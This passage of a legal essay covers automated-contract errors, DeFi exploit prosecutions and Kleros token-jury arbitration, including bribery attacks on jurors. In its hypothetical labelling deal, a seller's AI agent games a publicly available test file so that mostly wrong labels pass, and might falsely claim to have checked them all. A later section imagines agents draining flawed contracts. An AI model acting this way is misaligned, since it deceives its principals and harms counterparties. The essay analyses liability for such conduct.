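The rule protects an individual who makes an error in dealing with someone else's agent. It does not cover an error by the individual's own agent, or a deal between two agents. Under a separate rule, if the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have detected by following it too. The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* applies both rules to a change or error that occurs "in a transmission between parties". The Act leaves all other cases to the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake.

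Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law is broader, though countries that adopt the model law may leave this article out. It starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of what it does. But the other party cannot rely on an action by the system if two conditions are met:

- The party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the action was unexpected.

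The article applies to both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, whether the cause was a programming error, outside interference or a system that worked as designed. The parties can agree to exclude it, and exchanges can still apply their own rules for reversing erroneous trades.

Quoine's customers would have had a better chance under article 8, because they would not have needed to show a mistake about a term or unconscionable conduct. They could hardly have expected the exchange's software to pay 10 bitcoin for an ether on their behalf. The second condition would have been harder to meet, because nobody at B2C2 learned of the trades until the next morning. A court would still have had to decide what B2C2 could reasonably be expected to have known overnight.

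### The buyer's mistake about the test

The buyer in the labelling deal mistakenly assumed that the score on 500 images would show how accurate all 10,000 labels were. It understood the price and paid the agreed $12,000. A rule like the exchanges' would not help, because nothing is wrong with the price, and the parties never set a limit on how far accuracy across the whole order could fall below the test score.

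At common law, the buyer's assumption probably does not invalidate the contract. The majority in *Quoine* relied on a 2008 English case about a settlement between two companies. The first had calculated its claim using the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The second noticed and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding. A seller who knows that a test is weak and says nothing is in much the same position as the second company.

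An older case about oats shows what the buyer would have to prove. A racehorse trainer bought oats after seeing a sample, then refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. In 1871 the judges held that he could refuse the oats only if the seller knew he thought he was being *promised* old oats, and that it was not enough for the seller to know he thought the oats were old.

The labelling buyer would therefore have to show that it believed the seller was promising accurate labels on every image, and that the seller's side knew the buyer believed this. The buyer needs to argue that it misunderstood the term "labelled" only if a court decides that the term did not mean correctly labelled. Otherwise, the seller broke the contract and the buyer does not need to prove a mistake.

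The seller's log would then be the most important evidence. An entry recording that the buyer seemed to think all 10,000 labels were guaranteed would be much more useful than one recording that the test file was public, which would show only that the agent knew the test was weak. The entry would have to date from before the agreement, because what the agent learned while doing the work would not count. Without such an entry the buyer would probably fail, because nobody at the seller's company knew about the shortcut and a reasonable trader might have assumed that the buyer had chosen a cheap test.

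Article 8 probably wouldn't help either. The buyer would have to disown its agent's acceptance of the test, but a company that lets an agent negotiate can expect it to agree on a test, sometimes a poor one. The seller's shortcut was more surprising, but the article allows a party to disown only what its own system did. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer a broader definition in their draft terms, which treats an outcome as unexpected if the system departs from the objectives its user set in accordance with the contract. That might cover an agent that was told to get accurate labels and accepted a test that could not ensure them, but the two companies would have had to adopt the definition beforehand.

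The buyer's chances are better under American law. Under the Restatement, a mistake about a basic assumption of the contract can be enough to undo it, even if the mistake does not concern a term, as long as it seriously affects the bargain and the other side had reason to know of it. The seller would reply that a company takes the risk of such a mistake when its agent accepts a test file without checking whether the file is public. A court could reasonably decide this either way.

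Even if the buyer succeeds, it might also recover less than it hopes. When a court undoes a contract, each side normally gives back what it received. The buyer cannot usefully return labels, so it would probably have to pay for their value. At the contract rate of $1.20 each, the 6,190 correct labels come to $7,428, which would leave a refund of $4,572, only slightly more than the price reduction of about $4,180 for breach of contract. The refund should be larger in practice, since correct labels are worth less when nobody knows which ones they are. But the buyer would get most of its money back only if the labels were nearly useless.

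The buyer cannot avoid these difficulties by claiming that the seller has been unjustly enriched. The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *Quoine* because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts. The labelling buyer should therefore argue breach first and mistake only as an alternative.

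## When exploiting the code is a crime

A buyer who cannot get its money back under the contract may consider going to the police. In the United States, the result depends heavily on which offence prosecutors charge, because the same conduct can amount to one offence and not another. Federal law has no general crime of stealing from a private person, so federal prosecutors usually treat draining a smart contract as fraud, computer fraud or market manipulation.

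In each of three recent cases in the federal court in Manhattan, the defendants took at least $25 million by exploiting the way a program worked. Judges acquitted the defendants of wire fraud in two of the cases because prosecutors had not proved a false statement. In the third, prosecutors did not charge wire fraud, and the jury convicted.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using the internet or another form of electronic communication. Prosecutors in these cases had to prove intent to defraud and a material false statement, meaning one that could influence the decision to part with the money. A promise can be a false statement if the person making it never intends to keep it, and conduct can imply a statement. The law requires a falsehood because a fraudster persuades victims to hand over their property, unlike a burglar,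 who may do just as much harm without deceiving anyone.

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, who often resemble burglars. For most offences under the Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant accessed a computer without permission or exceeded his permission. Another offence covers someone who knowingly sends a program, code or command to a computer and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A defendant can commit this offence without deceiving anyone.

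Unauthorised access is hard to prove when a program is open to everyone. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate with his own valid login. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. The appeals court for New York had reached a similar conclusion about another police officer in 2015. DeFi Education Fund (2025), a group that lobbies for blockchain finance, cites both decisions in a brief supporting two of the defendants described below. A public smart contract accepts commands from anyone with a wallet, so an attacker can argue that he used a permission everybody has.

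To prove market manipulation, prosecutors generally have to show that a trader deliberately created an artificial price, which he can do without making any statement.

| Case and charge | Main point to prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg, commodities fraud and manipulation | Deceptive or manipulative trading, with a link to New York | Jury convicted in 2024; judge vacated the convictions in 2025 over venue |
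| Eisenberg, wire fraud | Material false statement | Jury convicted in 2024; judge acquitted in 2025; prosecutors appealed |
| Peraire-Bueno, wire fraud | Material false statement | Jury deadlocked in 2025; judge acquitted in 2026 |
| Spalletta, computer fraud | Unauthorised access, or damage without authorisation | Jury convicted in 2026 |

### Mango Markets and the borrowed $100 million

Mango Markets was a platform where people could trade and borrow cryptocurrency without anyone approving the loans. Its program valued each user's holdings at prices supplied by oracles and lent against that value. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts and took both sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, so that one account would gain whatever the other lost. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, where little of it was traded, and the price rose more than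 tenfold.

The winning account now showed a large profit on paper. The program accepted this profit as collateral, and Eisenberg borrowed more than $100 million that other users had deposited. The whole operation took about half an hour. The price then collapsed, and the collateral no longer covered the loans. He returned part of the money in a settlement with the platform's token holders.

At his 2024 trial, his lawyer told the jury that the trades were "fully compliant with Mango Markets contracts", according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense*. The jury convicted him on all three counts, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict on 23 May 2025. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) notes that courts rarely overturn verdicts, especially over venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case in a district connected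 with the crime.

Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found too little connection with New York to support the two commodities counts. That ruling concerned where he could be tried and does not imply that his trading was lawful. Prosecutors may retry a defendant whom they first tried in the wrong place, under a 2023 Supreme Court decision, so they could presumably bring those counts again elsewhere.

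The wire fraud count failed because the judge found no proof that Eisenberg had made a false statement, a reason that matters more to other users of smart contracts. Prosecutors argued that he had lied by presenting his position as genuine collateral and by "borrowing" money he never meant to repay. But Mango Markets had no terms under which a borrower promised to repay, and the program lent to anyone whose account showed enough value.

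Mango Markets' lack of rules did not protect everything Eisenberg did. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court considered the platform's design when it assessed his conduct there, but judged his purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. Someone who moves a price on one exchange to exploit a program on another cannot defend both steps by arguing that the program allowed them.

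Prosecutors have appealed the wire fraud acquittal, arguing that the judge "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. Another Manhattan judge was still comparing her case with Eisenberg's in mid-November 2026, which would be unlikely if the acquittal had been overturned by then. If prosecutors win, the court can reinstate the jury's verdict without a new trial.

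### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

The other judge, Jessica Clarke, heard the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The case concerned how Ethereum orders transactions. Computers called validators take turns adding a block of transactions to the chain. Many validators use MEV-Boost, a program through which traders compete to have their own ordering of transactions included. MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from choosing the order.

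Some traders run bots that look for other people's large pending token purchases. The bot buys the same token first, lets the purchase push the price up, and sells immediately afterwards, which traders call a sandwich. To stop validators from copying or altering these trades, an intermediary called a relay first shows the validator only a summary of the block that contains them. The relay releases the contents after the validator has signed the summary, which commits the validator to that block.

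According to the indictment, the brothers used their own validators to set a trap in April 2023:

1. They placed orders for thinly traded tokens as bait.
2. The bots prepared sandwiches, committing about $25 million to buy those tokens first.
3. When one of the brothers' validators had its turn, it sent the relay a signature for a summary that contained invalid data. A flaw in the relay's code caused it to release the contents anyway.
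4. The brothers kept the bots' purchases in the block but replaced their own bait with sales of the same tokens. They received the $25 million, and the bots ended up with tokens that almost nobody wanted.

The trial over the exchange, which took about 12 seconds, lasted three weeks. The jurors deliberated for three days without agreeing, and Judge Clarke declared a mistrial, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports. She acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her finding that the scheme may have "frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design but involved no misrepresentation that could support a fraud charge. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

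The indictment also included charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to receive stolen property. Both charges require that the money came from a crime, so they were hard to sustain once the fraud charge had failed.

This acquittal is probably harder to overturn than Eisenberg's. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked, because there is no guilty verdict to reinstate and a second trial would violate the rule against double jeopardy.

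### Whether a person can lie to a machine

WeirFoulds, a Canadian law firm, reads the Eisenberg decision as finding that an automated smart contract could not receive a false representation of the kind prosecutors alleged. If that were a general rule, nobody could defraud a program. Venable reads the decision more narrowly, as finding that prosecutors did not prove a false statement in this case.

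The narrower reading is probably right. A borrower who types a false income into an online loan form has lied to the lender, even if a program approves the loan and no employee reads the form. Jonathan Schmalfeld, a lawyer who commented on the case for Bloomberg Law, observed that Eisenberg "didn't even lie to the machine", which assumes that lying to a machine is possible. In English law, the Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false representations submitted to a device that responds without human involvement.

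Eisenberg distorted the token's price by buying it, but his trades gave the program accurate information because the token really was trading at that price. The brothers' signature is harder to explain as truthful, since it covered data that did not describe a valid block. But they sent it to the relay, while the people who lost money were the traders behind the bots. Judge Clarke found that none of the brothers' actions amounted to a material misrepresentation to those traders.

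Prosecutors reply, with some force, that people communicate through conduct, including on blockchains. Someone who offers collateral implies that it is not a sham. A validator who joins a shared system implies that it will follow the procedure everyone else relies on, which prosecutors called the "honest validator" theory. There are also people behind the programs. Mango's depositors did not agree to give their savings to anyone who could distort a price for half an hour, and a rule that excuses this would reward thieves for choosing platforms with no staff. The jury in Eisenberg's case unanimously accepted such an argument, while the jury in the brothers' case could not agree on whether to reject it.

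The defence relies mainly on fair notice, the constitutional principle that people must be able to find out what the criminal law forbids before they act. The brothers made this argument in a motion published by the law firm Steptoe. If a platform has no rules, a trader must guess which unwritten expectations a prosecutor will later treat as promises. Toon reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, worried that the honest validator theory would let the government write its own code of conduct for Ethereum. The bots were also trying to profit at other users' expense by rearranging transactions, so it is unclear what standard of honesty everyone in that market had accepted.

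The defence has the better argument on wire fraud. In July 2025, the appeals court for New York vacated the convictions of Nathaniel Chastain, who had used confidential information from his job at a digital-art marketplace to trade for profit. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict him for departing from traditional standards of honesty and fair play. Steptoe's *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction in Crypto Insider Trading Case* describes the problem as a conviction based on vague ideas of social convention. A prosecutor who argues only that a defendant violated the spirit of a program's design faces much the same objection. This leaves a gap in protection for victims, but prosecutors had another statute available.

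### Uranium Finance and the computer fraud charge

Uranium Finance was an exchange built on liquidity pools, smart contracts that hold two currencies and let users swap one for the other. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused Jonathan Spalletta of exploiting it twice in April 2021 (press release, *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*). He allegedly first repeated a series of transactions that let him withdraw far more reward tokens than he was due, worth about $1.4 million, and kept part of this under an agreement that prosecutors called a sham "bug bounty". Twenty days after the first exploit, they say, he took about $53.3 million from 26 pools, and the exchange shut down.

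The second exploit used an arithmetic error. After each swap, a pool of this kind checks that the product of its two balances has not fallen. Uranium's programmers had multiplied each new balance by 10,000 but compared the result with a figure calculated using 1,000. Because the check multiplies the two balances together, the tenfold error became a hundredfold one, and the product could fall to a hundredth of its earlier value and still pass. A user could therefore put in a tiny amount of one currency and take out nearly all of the other, which nobody could have mistaken for an intended feature.

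Prosecutors charged Spalletta with computer fraud and money laundering, but not wire fraud. They announced the charges ten months after the Eisenberg ruling and may well have wanted to avoid having to prove that he lied. In the press release, they still called the first set of transactions "deceptive". They also responded to the claim that cryptocurrency is different by saying that "Stealing from a crypto exchange is stealing". That fairly explains why the victims deserve protection, but the jury still had to decide whether the conduct was computer fraud.

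Before the trial, Spalletta's lawyers argued that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. Judge Jed Rakoff evidently did not think this was enough to dismiss the case, because it went to trial. Other defendants can infer little from that about the argument's strength, since a judge may let a charge proceed because it is properly worded or because a disputed fact is for the jury to decide.

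At trial the defence also contested identity, arguing in its opening that prosecutors could not prove "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. Prosecutors had chat messages attributed to Spalletta, including "There was a bug in a smart contract, and I exploited it". In closing, the defence returned to the charge itself, arguing that the heist had not damaged the exchange, Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* reports.

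The jury convicted him on both counts in October 2026 after a six-day trial (McClallen, 2026, *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist*). It deliberated for about two hours, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

The argument over damage and the ten-year maximum sentence both suggest that prosecutors used the offence of causing damage without authorisation, which would not have required them to prove that Spalletta was barred from accessing a public contract. The defence argument still has some force, because he did not change the code, and taking a bank's money is different from breaking its computers. A prosecutor can answer that the pools existed for trading, and that commands that empty them make the system unavailable for that purpose.

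Jurors do not give reasons, so the verdict does not establish that every profitable use of a bug counts as damage. The trial was partly about whether Spalletta was the person responsible, and a defendant who admits sending the commands could make the legal argument more forcefully. Still, prosecutors have now won a conviction for exploiting flawed code without relying on a wire fraud charge.

### What the acquittals leave open

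Judge Clarke limited her decision to the charges and evidence before her. She said she was not deciding whether the brothers' behaviour was "right or moral", or whether it was some other crime. Prosecutors did not charge the brothers or Eisenberg with computer fraud, so neither judge had to decide whether that charge would have applied.

Prosecutors may also have time to bring other charges. Federal crimes must generally be charged within five years, and the Manhattan office announced the charges against Spalletta nine days before the fifth anniversary of his first exploit. For the Ethereum trades, five years would run until April 2028. A new charge would be difficult if it depended on a fact that the acquittal had settled in the brothers' favour.

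A victim can bring a civil claim whatever happens in the criminal case. The claimant usually must show only that its claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Claims for breach of contract or mistake also don't require proof that the defendant lied. The American commodities and securities regulators filed civil cases against Eisenberg in January 2023, more than a year before the jury convicted him.

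Both judges also dealt with systems that had no written rules. A platform could require users to promise to repay what they borrow, or to confirm that they do not control both sides of a trade. A user who agreed to such terms while planning to break them would have made an explicit false statement, and the Eisenberg ruling would do little to protect him.

Written terms would help prosecutors less in proving unauthorised access. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether contracts and policies can limit a person's access or only technical barriers can. If only technical barriers count, someone who ignores a platform's terms may have broken a contract without committing computer fraud.

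### If an AI agent finds the flaw

Prosecutors accused all of these defendants of planning what they did. An AI agent, however, might find and exploit a flaw without anyone planning it. Wire fraud and the damage offence both require intent, and prosecutors cannot charge a program, so they have to find a person or company that had the required intent.

Intent is fairly easy to prove if someone told the agent to look for flaws and take the money. Federal law treats a person who deliberately causes a criminal act as if he had carried it out himself, whether he used software or any other tool. Xiao and colleagues scanned for exploitable contracts only in simulation. Someone who ran the same scan on a live blockchain and let the agent keep the money it found would struggle to deny intent.

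The case is harder when a company asks its software agent to earn a return on its cash and learns afterwards that the agent drained somebody's pool. American companies can be criminally liable for what their employees and agents do at work, if the act was at least partly for the company's benefit. But this rule attributes a human wrongdoer's intent to the company, and a program is not an agent in the legal sense. If no person intended the exploit, there is probably no intent to attribute to the company.

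A company cannot protect itself by deliberately staying ignorant. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 2011, a person is wilfully blind, and so counts as knowing a fact, if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that had seen its agent drain one contract, then switched off the logs and ran it again, might meet this test, but a company that was merely careless would not. The first such exploit by a poorly supervised agent may therefore not be a crime, even if the same act by a trader at the company would have been one.

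Criminal courts should be much more reluctant than civil courts to treat an agent's logged reasoning as its principal's knowledge. Doing so would mean punishing someone for a thought that no person had, and defendants normally get the benefit of any doubt about what a criminal statute covers.

The log would still be useful evidence. Spalletta's messages mattered because prosecutors could present them as his own account of what he had done. An agent's statement that it had found a bug would not be an admission by its principal, but a log might show that a manager read the statement and told the agent to continue. The instruction may be the most important record. "Find contracts that pay out more than they should" is much more incriminating than "invest this money". The parties would then argue about who wrote the instruction rather than who was at the keyboard.

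A company that keeps the money after learning how it was taken may not be laundering it if nobody committed a crime in taking it, because money laundering requires proceeds of a crime. The owners of the pool would then have to rely on a civil claim. But if the company lies to them about where the money went, that could be a separate fraud.

### The labelling deal and the criminal law

The seller in the labelling deal probably committed no crime. The 98% score was true, and the oracle reported it accurately. The buyer might argue that the seller hid that it knew about the public file, but silence in a commercial negotiation is not usually fraud unless the law imposes a duty to speak.

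The buyer's best argument is that the seller made a false promise. The seller agreed to label 10,000 images, and if that meant labelling them correctly, its agent broke the promise. But the appeals court for New York held in 2016, in a case about mortgages sold by the lender Countrywide, that a breach of contract is fraud only if the party already intended to break the promise when making it. The buyer would therefore need to know when the seller's agent chose the shortcut. If the agent chose it after the agreement, there was no false promise. Even if the choice came earlier and the promise was possibly false, prosecutors would still have to show that a person intended to deceive the buyer, and nobody at the seller's company knew about the shortcut.

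Unlike the parties in Mango Markets, the two agents negotiated in words, which helps the buyer because there may be a statement to examine. Suppose the seller's agent wrote on delivery that it had checked all 10,000 labels with equal care. That statement would be false, and it could be material if it persuaded the buyer not to inspect the labels before the contract released the money. If a manager had approved the message knowing it was false, the case would look like ordinary fraud.

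Computer fraud fits these facts less well. The file was public, the seller submitted its labels in the normal way, and the contract still worked normally after it had paid. The answer might change if the buyer had protected the file with a password and the seller's agent had guessed the password. Opening the file would then be unauthorised access on almost any reading of the Act, although prosecutors would again have to link the break-in to a person's intent.

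Even with better evidence, federal prosecutors would be unlikely to spend much time on a $12,000 case. The buyer has to find someone else to decide the dispute.

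## Sending the dispute to a jury of token holders

A $12,000 dispute between companies in different countries is usually too small for a lawsuit. Some blockchain projects offer a token jury instead. They draw jurors at random from people who have staked a digital token, or locked it up as a deposit, and jurors earn money by voting with the majority. The best-known project is Kleros, which runs on Ethereum. Its jurors can decide what "accuracy" meant in a deal, which a smart contract cannot do. If the money is still in escrow, their ruling moves it directly.

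### How Kleros decides a case

Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros*, set out the procedure:

1. **Escrow.** The parties put the money into a smart contract that names Kleros as arbitrator. They choose a specialised court, the number of jurors and the outcomes on offer, such as "refund the buyer" or "pay the seller".
2. **Evidence.** If they disagree, one of them raises a dispute and both submit evidence. The escrow contract determines who pays the jurors' fees.
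3. **Draw.** People who want to serve stake Kleros's token, PNK, in a court. A program fills each seat at random, in proportion to stake. An account with a tenth of the stake has a one in ten chance at each seat and can win several.
4. **Vote.** Each juror first submits a coded version of the vote and reveals it after voting closes, so that nobody can copy it. Some low-value courts skip this step. The outcome with the most votes wins.
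5. **Transfer of stake.** Jurors who voted for a losing outcome forfeit part of their stake to those who voted for the winner, who also share the fees.
6. **Appeal.** A dissatisfied party can pay for a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one. A panel of three becomes seven, then 15, then 31. After enough appeals the case moves to a broader court and finally to the General Court.

The final ruling determines which jurors gain or lose money in every round, so a first-round juror can vote with the majority of that panel and still lose money if a later panel disagrees.

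### What the payments reward

Suppose each of *M* jurors brings in a fee *f* and risks a deposit *D*. If *k* of them voted for the outcome that finally wins, each of those *k* gains

(*Mf* + (*M* − *k*)*D*) / *k*,

and each of the others loses *D*. With three jurors, a fee of $10 and a deposit of $20, a unanimous panel earns $10 each. If the panel splits two to one, the two winners gain $25 each and the third juror loses $20.

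This is meant to make careful work pay better than guessing. Suppose a juror spends $5 worth of time reading the evidence, which gives them an 80% chance of picking the winning outcome, and the other jurors are equally careful. By Lesaege and colleagues' formula, the careful juror expects to gain about $4.76, while one who flips a coin expects to lose about $1.40.

But the formula depends on the winning outcome, which may not be the right one. To connect the two, Kleros relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. That place was better than others only because each person expected the other to think of it. Kleros's designers expect the honest answer to be the focal point for jurors.

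*Guessing Is Not Judging*, by Hochgürtel and the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller, objects that most disputes that reach a jury have no obvious answer, because otherwise the parties would have settled. A shared prejudice or misreading can also be a focal point, so jurors who expect others to make a mistake have a reason to make it too. Lesaege and colleagues' own proof supports part of this objection. It shows that, in a planned version with ranked votes, a juror who cannot affect the result does best to rank the outcomes by their chance of winning.

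Kleros's defenders reply that jurors have to predict the decision of a later panel whose members nobody knows yet. The easiest way to predict what many careful strangers will decide may well be to work out what the evidence supports. Judges who dislike being reversed make similar predictions about appeal courts, although they don't lose money when they are wrong.

Larger panels help only if jurors are more often right than wrong. *Accord* (Schuh 2026), which proposes a rival system on the Solana blockchain, uses a standard formula for the chance that a majority is correct when jurors err independently. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right, a panel of three is right about 65% of the time and a panel of 31 about 87%. If each has only a 40% chance, the figures fall to 35% and 13%. Appealing to a larger panel therefore makes a wrong ruling more likely when most jurors tend to misread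 the case.

### Letter against purpose before a jury

A literal reading has an advantage as a focal point because every juror reads the same words but may expect the others to infer a different purpose. The literal answer is probably the safer vote when a term contains a number, the evidence of purpose is long or disputed, and the jurors know little about the trade. A vote based on purpose becomes safer when the literal result is plainly absurd, or when earlier rulings or a published policy favour reading for purpose.

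Kleros's courts have policies that work like a judge's instructions to a jury. Under the General Court's policy, which also applies in the other courts, jurors should follow the spirit of a dispute unless the contract or their own court's policy provides otherwise. Even a juror who only wants to predict how the others will vote has reason to consider the policy, because the others have read it too. On appeal, jurors who lack the skills to judge a specialised case should uphold the lower ruling unless they see signs of an attack, such as bribery.

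In Kleros's 2018 pilot, Doges on Trial, people submitted pictures of "doges", the Shiba Inu dogs of an internet joke, and others could challenge a picture before a jury. The court's policy required only that the picture contain a doge, so a literal reading would admit a picture of a doge beside a cat. Kleros's *Doges on Trial Part 3* identifies 11 such pictures, of which jurors admitted two early on and rejected the other nine. Jurors became much more likely to reject them over time, so a kind of precedent replaced the literal reading.

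Someone also submitted a portrait of a doge, as Venice's chief magistrate was once called. A juror who knew this might still vote "not doge" because the other jurors might not know it. Captions explaining who the man was seemed to help, though not in every case. In a commercial dispute, a party that relies on an unusual trade meaning of a term should explain it to all the jurors, since convincing one expert may not be enough.

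A more serious dispute arose when Kleros offered 50 ether to anyone who could get a cat onto the list. LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* describes how a user called Ricky succeeded with a photograph taken from an angle that hid what the animal was. The rules required a picture to "clearly display a doge or a cat". Coopérative Kleros, the company behind the project, refused to pay because nobody could tell which it was. Both sides agreed to let Kleros jurors decide, and the company won.

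LexDAO thinks the jurors got both the wording and the purpose wrong, because the animal was in plain view and the experiment was supposed to test whether users could identify it. A reader replied that the wording could be read either way, which seems right. The bigger problem is that the jurors held tokens issued by one of the parties, so their vote is weak evidence of how a disinterested jury would choose between wording and purpose.

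### A bribe that may cost nothing

Paying jurors to agree also lets an attacker bribe them in an unusual way. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits Andrew Miller with the idea. *P* is the normal reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small amount added to it.

Suppose voting with the majority earns $10 and voting against it earns nothing. An attacker promises $11 to anyone who votes for the false answer if that answer loses. The attacker owes nothing if the false answer wins.

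| | Juror votes for the true answer | Juror votes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes for the true answer | $10 | $11, from the attacker |
| Majority votes for the false answer | $0 | $10 |

A juror earns more by voting for the false answer, whatever the majority does. If all the jurors reason this way, the false answer wins, the jurors collect their ordinary rewards, and the attacker pays nothing. Jurors don't have to believe that the attack will succeed, because the attacker bears the cost if it fails.

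A smart contract can make a briber's promise credible by holding the money and paying it out automatically. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study such contracts as a threat to blockchains themselves, and note that cryptography often makes it easy to verify that someone did what the briber wanted. Secret voting does not prevent this, because a juror can prove how he voted by disclosing the data behind his coded vote, as Schuh points out about his own design.

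Deposits increase the bribe an attacker has to promise. If a losing juror also forfeits a $20 deposit, the attacker has to promise $31 to leave the juror with $11. But the attacker pays only if the attack fails, so a successful attack still costs nothing.

**Appeals** increase that risk. Suppose the attacker wins unanimously before panels of three, seven and 15, then loses by 16 votes to 15 before a panel of 31. The attacker owes $31 to each of 40 jurors, or $1,240. Appeals also reward jurors who refuse the bribe. If two of the first three jurors take it and a later panel overturns them, the third collects all the fees and both deposits, a gain of $70. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. The incentive to refuse disappears if jurors expect the last panel to take the bribe too, and Buterin warns that this expectation can spread back through all the earlier rounds.

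**Counter-bribes** can remove the attacker's advantage. If the honest party promises $12 to anyone who votes for the true answer and loses, voting for the false answer no longer pays better in every case. A juror expects to earn more by voting for the true answer unless that answer has more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Only the briber whose side loses has to pay, as *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* discusses. But the honest party needs enough money to make the promise believable, so this defence favours whoever is richer.

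Jurors could also coordinate so that just over half vote for the truth and the rest collect the bribe. Lesaege and colleagues cite this as a defence. Buterin, who described it, also explained that it fails because each juror who was supposed to vote for the truth can earn more by switching.

**A fork** is the last resort, and is unlikely in a dispute over $12,000. Token holders can copy the whole system, reverse the disputed ruling in the copy and treat that copy as the real Kleros, which would make an attacker's tokens in the old version hard to sell. Lesaege and colleagues proposed a formal procedure for this, but Kleros had not built it when they wrote. They give a deep split between literal and purposive readers as one possible reason to fork. A fork punishes someone who has bought or keeps a large stake, but does not recover money that the original court has already released.

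CoinDesk (2018) reports that a user named Tristan Roberts tried to bribe jurors in the pilot, offering them 0.3 ether to admit a cat, but gave up because continuing would have cost more than the prize. This is mildly reassuring, but the prize was small and the jurors were enthusiasts for the project. Buterin thought such systems might work in practice without being sound in theory, because enough people are honest even when it costs them money.

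### The record so far

Kleros had settled more than 1,500 disputes by March 2023, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). Schuh's more recent figure is only "more than 1,000" since 2019, so there is no good current total. The cases involve entries on curated lists, token listings, escrow and insurance claims. In many of them, jurors decide whether an item meets a published standard, which is simpler than deciding what two companies meant by a contract. By November 2020, about 400 people had served as jurors in almost 500 disputes and earned about $123,000 in fees, or roughly $250 per dispute.

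There appears to be no published rate of juror turnout or of reversals on appeal across these cases. The accuracy of the rulings is also unknown. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, a 2020 paper on escrow design, found no empirical study of Kleros's error rate and called the claim that truth is the jurors' focal point a conjecture. Later figures are mostly counts of cases, which don't measure accuracy.

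The pilot has the most detailed figures, though they come from Kleros itself. *Doges on Trial* reports that by late October 2018 users had submitted 1,035 images and disputed 135 of them. Jurors cast 905 votes over 189 rounds of voting, including appeals, and 155 of those rounds were unanimous. A strong focal point would produce this much agreement, but the cases may also have been easy, since most people can recognise a dog and challengers had a reason to contest only pictures they expected jurors to reject.

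Kleros also tested whether a lazy juror could have profited by always voting "not doge", which received 70% of the votes. Such a juror would have lost about 49 more deposits than he gained. But the calculation leaves out the fees he would have earned, so it doesn't show that he would have lost money overall.

Only 49 accounts staked tokens in the pilot, and the median session had between 18 and 19. In the median session, the largest account held 32% of the stake. An account of that size has about a 24% chance of winning a majority on a panel of three seats, but only about a 2% chance on a panel of 31. Appeals enlarge the panel, which makes it resemble the pool more closely. They therefore protect well against a large minority holder, but they make someone with more than half the stake more likely to control the panel.

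This may have affected a real case. In *The Kleros experiment has failed*, the pseudonymous writer deepfivalue alleges that linked accounts with money in an insurance pool held more than half the votes in several rounds of a dispute over a claim on that pool. The writer was involved in the case and admits to bias, and nobody appears to have confirmed the allegation independently. Even so, a system with anonymous jurors cannot reliably exclude people with an interest in the result.

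Aragon Court, a rival with almost the same design, never attracted much business and had settled fewer than 50 disputes by March 2023. In November 2023 the Aragon Association, which ran the wider project, announced that it would dissolve and offered holders ether in exchange for its token. After that, the court probably had no chance of growing. A token jury needs a steady flow of cases because few people will keep money staked if they don't earn fees.

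### Enforcing a ruling in court

If the money is in escrow, the contract carries out the jury's ruling without a court, but if the loser already has the money, the winner needs a court to enforce it. The 1958 New York Convention obliges courts in more than 170 jurisdictions to enforce arbitral awards made abroad, with a short list of exceptions. A court may refuse, for example, if a party had no proper chance to present its case or if the arbitration did not follow the procedure the parties had agreed.

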